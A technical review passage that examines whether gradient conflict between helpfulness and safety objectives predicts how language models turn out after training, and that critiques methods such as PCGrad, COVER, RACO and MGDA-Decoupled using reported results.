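A consistent pair is also only weak evidence against a trade-off. With ten responses and two objectives, at least one pair is consistent unless one ranking is the exact reverse of the other (ignoring ties). Even a prompt with a severe trade-off can easily have one, such as a clear refusal and a muddled refusal. The preferred response in a consistent pair is better on both objectives, so training on such pairs moves a model towards the Pareto front. Two responses on the front never form a consistent pair, so consistent pairs exclude the comparisons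 that determine how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

An experiment on HelpSteer2 suggests that some trade-off remains. Xu and colleagues kept the same pool of responses but dropped the consistency requirement and chose pairs only for their difference in helpfulness. The win rate rose from 62.9% to 69.6%, and the harmless rate fell from 84.2% to 70.0%. Adding a small share of slightly inconsistent pairs to the consistent ones also raised helpfulness and slightly reduced safety, but a share above 20% could push the harmless rate below that of other methods.

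This remaining tension could still arise because the model fails to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. AdvBench measures safety on harmful requests, and AlpacaEval measures helpfulness on general ones, so a model that recognised the difference could in principle do well on both. To find a trade-off between values on a single request, researchers would need to score the same set of responses for both safety and helpfulness, and that set would need to include safe and useful answers.

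## Does measured conflict predict what the trained model does?

So far there is little evidence that gradient conflict predicts how safe or helpful a trained model will be. In the most relevant recent experiments on language models, accuracy fell by almost a third from its peak while the gradients of the different objectives seldom opposed each other. Most other studies instead test whether a model is better when the training algorithm reduces conflict.

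Testing whether conflict predicts a model's behavior takes different evidence from testing whether an intervention works. To test prediction, a researcher measures conflict early in many training runs and checks whether the runs with more conflict later lose more safety or helpfulness. To test an intervention, the researcher trains with and without it and compares the final models, and it can work even if measured conflict doesn't predict those losses.

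### What gradient surgery changes besides conflict

PCGrad, which removes the opposing part of each gradient, also changes the weights of the objectives and the length of the step. For two conflicting gradients with cosine $c$, collecting the terms of its combined update gives

$$\left(1 - c\,\frac{n_S}{n_H}\right) g_H + \left(1 - c\,\frac{n_H}{n_S}\right) g_S .$$

Since $c$ is negative, both multipliers are above 1, and the shorter gradient gets the larger one. In the earlier example, the helpfulness gradient has length 4, the safety gradient has length 1, and their cosine is −0.6. The multipliers are therefore 1.15 for helpfulness and 3.4 for safety, so this step is identical to ordinary training with about three times as much weight on safety and a 15% higher learning rate. If the resulting model is safer, a fixed safety weight of three might have worked just as well without any gradient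 measurements.

Noise can trigger the same reweighting. Even when the true gradients are at right angles, noise makes PCGrad intervene at about half of the steps, so the weights vary at random. This variation can affect how well a model generalises. Royer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that many methods for avoiding conflict act as regularisation, and that simpler tricks such as early stopping often work equally well.

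Measured conflict could still predict what the trained model does even if gradient surgery fails to improve it. If no available response is both safe and helpful, conflict could correctly predict a loss of safety or helpfulness that no update rule can prevent.

### Conflict rates in image models

In 2023, Royer and colleagues compared conflict rates with performance in image models. Models with very high rates usually performed poorly, for example early in training. Among runs with lower rates, the rate correlated weakly with performance. A very high conflict rate may therefore indicate a poor model, but the model's current score would often show this too.

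Royer and colleagues trained models jointly on photographs and sketches, and compared them with models of the same size trained on one kind of image. Small joint models did worse than the separate ones, and large joint models did better. Yet across their experiments, model size had little effect on the conflict rate, so the rate is of little use for predicting whether joint training will help or harm at a given model size.

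Comparing pairs of datasets within one model looked more promising, though the evidence is a single outlier. Of the six image styles in the DomainNet dataset, quick drawings stood out both in how often their gradients conflicted with the others' and in how joint training affected the results.

Royer and colleagues also compared gradient methods against fixed weights. To find the weights, they trained a population of models in parallel, repeatedly replacing the worst with altered copies of the best. They then retrained a model with the weights they found. The table gives average accuracy for a small network on DomainNet and a six-layer network on eight groups of facial attributes.

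| Method | DomainNet (%) | Facial attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 46.8 | 91.23 |
| Fixed weights from a search | 48.0 | 91.21 and 91.28 (two search methods) |
| PCGrad | 42.8 | 91.18 |
| Conflict-averse gradient descent | 42.8 | 91.27 |

Every method was tuned over the same three learning rates, and each result is an average over two seeds. The searched weights had more tuning than the gradient methods, but the equal weights had no search and still beat PCGrad by four points on DomainNet. DomainNet has a single task across six styles of image, which is not what the gradient methods were designed for. On facial attributes, the differences are too small to rank the methods. The results are good evidence that conflict is often not worth correcting in image models, but they leave open whether the same is true of language models.

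### Accuracy can fall without much gradient conflict

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, define interference by what happens to the rewards, so it can occur with or without gradient conflict. An objective suffers interference if two things happen:

- its score falls from its peak by more than 15% of the range seen in the run, and by more than the usual variation between evaluations;
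- at least one other objective improves after that peak.

The 15% threshold was chosen after some of the results had been seen. Runs trained on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of their range, while the joint runs in the same comparison lost 23% to 45%. The gap is clear, but a threshold chosen this way needs testing on new runs.

Their main experiments use reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with three rewards. Accuracy is 1 for a correct final answer. Clarity is 1 if the response has a marked answer and visible steps. Conciseness is 1 if the response is shorter than the running average of all responses so far, so the incentive to shorten responses continues even as they get shorter.

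Lu and Jiang trained three small models with ten methods each. By their definition, 19 of the 30 runs had interference, and 18 of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. With equal weights, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.02 to a peak of about 0.50, then dropped to 0.36 as responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113. Training on accuracy alone ended at 0.54, only 0.06 below its peak, so joint training probably caused most of the drop. Both results are averages over three seeds.

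Lu and Jiang measured the cosine between the gradients of each pair of objectives throughout training in three models. The values were mostly non-negative and moved towards zero. This pattern was similar in all three models, even though interference differed sharply between them, so the conflict rate gave little warning of the interference.

This is strong evidence against using the raw cosine as a warning sign, but weaker evidence that the true gradients agreed. The cosines have no same-objective baseline, and all three rewards score the same responses, so noise and shared examples could both distort them. A few steps could also have been very harmful even though the cosines were "mostly non-negative". The accuracy figures come from test problems, while the gradients presumably come from training problems. The two need not move together, especially with just 300 training problems (60% of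 MATH-500).

To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang derive conditions under which training is guaranteed to approach the best total score. One condition is that the model already gives the best response a reasonable probability. They note that some of the required quantities take too much compute to calculate for a modern language model, so the explanation remains untested.

The study also provides little evidence about safety. It includes prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, but its harmlessness score comes from a classifier for toxic language, so a politely worded recipe for poisonous gas could score well. The model already scored 0.999 before any training. Helpfulness in that experiment is the number of words, up to 120.

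### When does an objective improve?

Lu and Jiang derive a condition based on the rewards. Let $s = \sum_j \lambda_j r_j$ be the weighted total of the rewards. Suppose the model moves to the best new distribution over responses, subject to a penalty for moving far. The new probability of a response $y$ is then proportional to $p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}$. For a small step size $\eta$, responses with above-average totals become slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely, so the average of reward $m$ changes by

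$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_y(r_m,\, s)\big].$$

An objective improves if the responses with higher totals also tend to score higher on that objective.

For helpfulness and safety on a single prompt, let the rewards have standard deviations $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_S$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The covariance between safety and the total is $\lambda_S\sigma_S^2 + \lambda_H\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_S$, so the safety reward falls when

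$$\lambda_S\sigma_S < -\rho\,\lambda_H\sigma_H .$$

This has the same form as the harm condition for gradients, with standard deviations in place of lengths and a correlation in place of the cosine. With equal weights, if the helpfulness reward's standard deviation is four times the safety reward's, safety falls whenever the correlation between the two rewards is below −0.25.

The covariance condition assumes that the model can change its responses to each prompt independently. A network with shared parameters cannot always do this, as with the earlier requests about bleach and poisonous gas. The gradient condition does not need this assumption, because the inner product of two gradients includes the effect that training on one prompt has on responses to others.

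The covariance didn't reliably predict the results either. Each result comes from a single run with equal weights, and the covariance is averaged over training steps and prompts.

| Dataset and objective | Mean covariance (hundredths) | Prompts with negative covariance | Score at start | Score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths), accuracy | 1.44 | 0% | 0.080 | 0.848 |
| MBPP (short programs), tests passed | 0.81 | 0% | 0.565 | 0.424 |
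| XSum (news summaries), coverage | 0.04 | 1.9% | 0.241 | 0.054 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −0.01 | 28.6% | 0.390 | 0.717 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 0.00 | 43.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The programs and summaries got worse despite a positive average covariance, while helpfulness rose even though its average was slightly negative. Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the law covering only one update at a time. This can't fully explain them, because small improvements at successive steps should add up to a large one. Large steps, effects between prompts, or differences between training and test data must also contribute.

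Their best case is IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions. Helpfulness, again measured by word count, had a negative covariance on 42% of the prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. Even this decline is small, since the standard deviation across seeds was 0.03.

### COVER, GradNorm and fixed weights

Lu and Jiang use the covariance in a training method called COVER. It tracks a running average of each objective's covariance with the update. Whenever that average is below a target, COVER raises the objective's weight for the next step, and it never lowers a weight directly. Lu and Jiang compare COVER with several methods, including MGDA and GradNorm, which adjusts the weights to balance the lengths of the objectives' gradients.

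In single runs on the two Qwen2.5 models, every comparison method, including GradNorm, lost at least 0.10 from its peak accuracy on MATH-500, except one that barely learned. MGDA lost the most, 0.42 on the base model, compared with 0.14 for equal weights and 0.04 for COVER. MGDA's poor result is less surprising if the gradients seldom opposed each other, because MGDA then has little conflict to resolve but still gives more weight to objectives with small gradients.

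Repeated runs were less favourable to COVER. Over three seeds, accuracy targets of 0.15 or less left the drop about as large as with equal weights. The highest target, 0.40, reduced it from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. But the covariance never reached that target, so COVER increased the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33% to 74% of the total. Responses also became longer. Lu and Jiang tested alternative fixed weights only on IFEval, so they did not make an obvious comparison, with a fixed weight on accuracy of, say, 60%.

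| Method on IFEval | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| COVER's average weights, held fixed | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| Fixed weights of 55%, 25% and 20% | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

These scores are averages over three seeds. COVER was best at following instructions, but its lead over equal weights (0.021) was smaller than the variation between runs with equal weights (0.039). Fixed weights of 55%, 25% and 20% did better than COVER on two objectives and worse on the third. GradNorm scored higher than COVER on helpfulness and lower on the other two, and its conciseness score varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.193. Which method is best depends on how much each objective matters.

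COVER doesn't use the gradients of separate objectives, so even if it had won easily, the result would have been evidence for watching rewards during training, not evidence that the cosine is a good predictor.

### RACO's clipped update

RACO, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, does act on gradients. It starts from the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, where the developer chooses the weights $w_i$. It then adds a correction of limited size, in four steps:

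1. Find non-negative weights $p_i$ that add up to one and minimise $G_p^\top g_0 + \kappa\|g_0\|\|G_p\|$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$. This is the step from conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) that protects the objective improving least.
2. Reduce any $p_i$ that exceeds the developer's weight: $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.
3. Form the clipped mixture $\tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$.
4. Update the model against $g_0 + \kappa\|g_0\|\,\tilde G/\|\tilde G\|$, or against $g_0$ alone if $\tilde G$ is zero.

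The constant $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Clipping stops the correction from giving an objective more weight than the developer wanted, but it also weakens the protection for that objective. Chen and colleagues give a two-parameter example in which the objectives have weights of 0.05 and 0.95 and gradients of $(1, -1.76)$ and $(-1, 0.24)$, with a cosine similarity of −0.68.

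| | Loss with weight 0.05 | Loss with weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain weighted training, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Plain weighted training, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

At the first step, CAGrad lowers both losses, while RACO raises the low-weight loss even more than plain training does. RACO's correction has a cosine of 0.98 with $g_0$ here, so it mainly lengthens the step, by a factor of nearly $1+\kappa$, which explains its early lead on the weighted loss. After 100 steps, plain training has the lowest weighted loss. Weighted training with a larger learning rate would be a useful comparison, although Adam would largely cancel a constant change in gradient length.

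The convergence theorem assumes smooth losses and a small enough step size. It guarantees that any point the training settles at is a critical point of the weighted loss $L_w$, and therefore Pareto critical. After $T$ steps, the smallest gradient so far satisfies

$$\min_{t<T}\|\nabla L_w(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta(1-\kappa^2)T}.$$

Setting $\kappa = 0$ turns RACO into plain weighted training, which has the same guarantee with a tighter bound. At $\kappa = 0.8$, the bound is 2.8 times as large. The theorem therefore shows that the correction does no lasting damage, but it gives no reason to expect a better trade-off. It also doesn't guarantee that every objective improves at each step, and Chen and colleagues note that the proof does not cover training on random batches.

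### RACO's results on safety

Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on BeaverTails pairs with helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They compared RACO with DPO on a fixed weighted loss and with AMoPO, which adapts its weights during training. Across five settings of the developer's weights, they report that RACO produced better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO's responses were slightly less harmless but considerably more helpful.

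GPT-5.1 also compared the responses directly, with instructions to put harmlessness first. At equal weights, RACO's win rates against the two alternatives ranged from 47.0% to 71.1% across the four models. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, they ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. With a weight of 0.2, RACO won fewer than half of the comparisons against both alternatives on the instruction-tuned Gemma model.

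The published percentages are multiples of 1/166, to within rounding, so each probably comes from 166 judgements (perhaps 83 questions, each judged with the answers in both orders). If two models were equally good, 166 independent judgements would give a win rate between about 42% and 58% in 95% of cases. At equal weights, four of the eight win rates are above that range and the other four are close to 50%. RACO seems to help some models, especially the base version of Gemma, but the win rates come with no measure of variation between training runs.

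Chen and colleagues also tuned the two methods unequally. They chose $\kappa$ separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, while the weighted loss has no equivalent setting to tune. A fairer comparison would put the same effort into tuning plain DPO, by searching over learning rates and a finer grid of weights.

These results also show little about whether conflict predicts the outcome. In a related experiment on summaries, Chen and colleagues count how often the labels conflict. In 60% of pairs, the better summary is also the longer one, so it is worse on conciseness. With one shared score, that gives a mean per-pair cosine of −0.2. On BeaverTails, they assume from the start that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Connecting that conflict to the results would require checking whether RACO gains most on the models whose gradients conflict most.

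### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas and colleagues propose MGDA-Decoupled, which divides each objective's gradient by its loss before choosing the weights. It finds non-negative weights $c_i$ that add up to one and minimise $\|\sum_i c_i g_i/L_i\|$, then applies them to the original gradients. An objective with a small gradient relative to its remaining loss gets more weight. On their toy problem, the method reached the common solution in 265 steps, less than a quarter as many as equal weights needed.

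Applying the weights to the original gradients can bring conflict back. Suppose the losses are 1 and 10 and the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-6, 8)$. After division by the losses, both gradients have length 1, so each gets a weight of one half. The weighted sum of the original gradients is $(-2.5, 4)$, whose inner product with the first gradient is −2.5, so the update raises the first loss. In DPO, all losses start at $\log 2$, so the method begins as ordinary MGDA and this problem can appear only once the losses differ.

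The language-model experiments use UltraFeedback data, with GPT-4o as the judge. For Gemma-2-2b, the overall net win rate (wins minus losses against the best responses in the dataset) rose by a statistically significant 2.3 points after training. The gains over equal fixed weights were only 0.3 to 0.7 points on the four separate objectives. The significance test compares each method with the model before training, not with equal weights. It resamples test prompts, so it doesn't cover variation between training runs. On a smaller Qwen model, an earlier variant that divides each gradient by its length had higher net win rates on three of the four objectives.

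Vári-Kakas and colleagues set the baseline's weights to one quarter each without tuning them. Conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness motivates the method, but harmlessness is not among the four UltraFeedback objectives. A clear, correct answer tends to score well on all four, so there may have been little conflict to remove.

### A direct test of prediction

A direct test needs many runs with the same update rule but different data mixtures, models and seeds. In each run, a researcher would measure the noise-corrected cosine and the norm ratio over the first 5% of steps. After training, they would compare the model's safety on new prompts with that of a safety-only run of the same length, and do the same for helpfulness.

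Conflict is worth measuring for this purpose only if it predicts the shortfall better than signals that are easier to obtain, such as the share of pairs with opposite labels or the safety score at the same early point in training. The researcher should fit the prediction on some data mixtures and test it on others. Otherwise, the prediction may only reflect which mixture a run used.

Detecting a correlation of 0.4 between measured conflict and the trained model's results, with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 47 independent runs. Detecting a correlation of 0.6 takes about 20. Fang and colleagues' comparison of helpfulness and harmlessness has only four versions, and the two with some conflict scored best. Lu and Jiang have final results for 30 runs on MATH-500. Adding the gradient cosines from early in each run would allow a rough first test of whether conflict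 predicts accuracy, although the ten different update rules would make the result harder to interpret.
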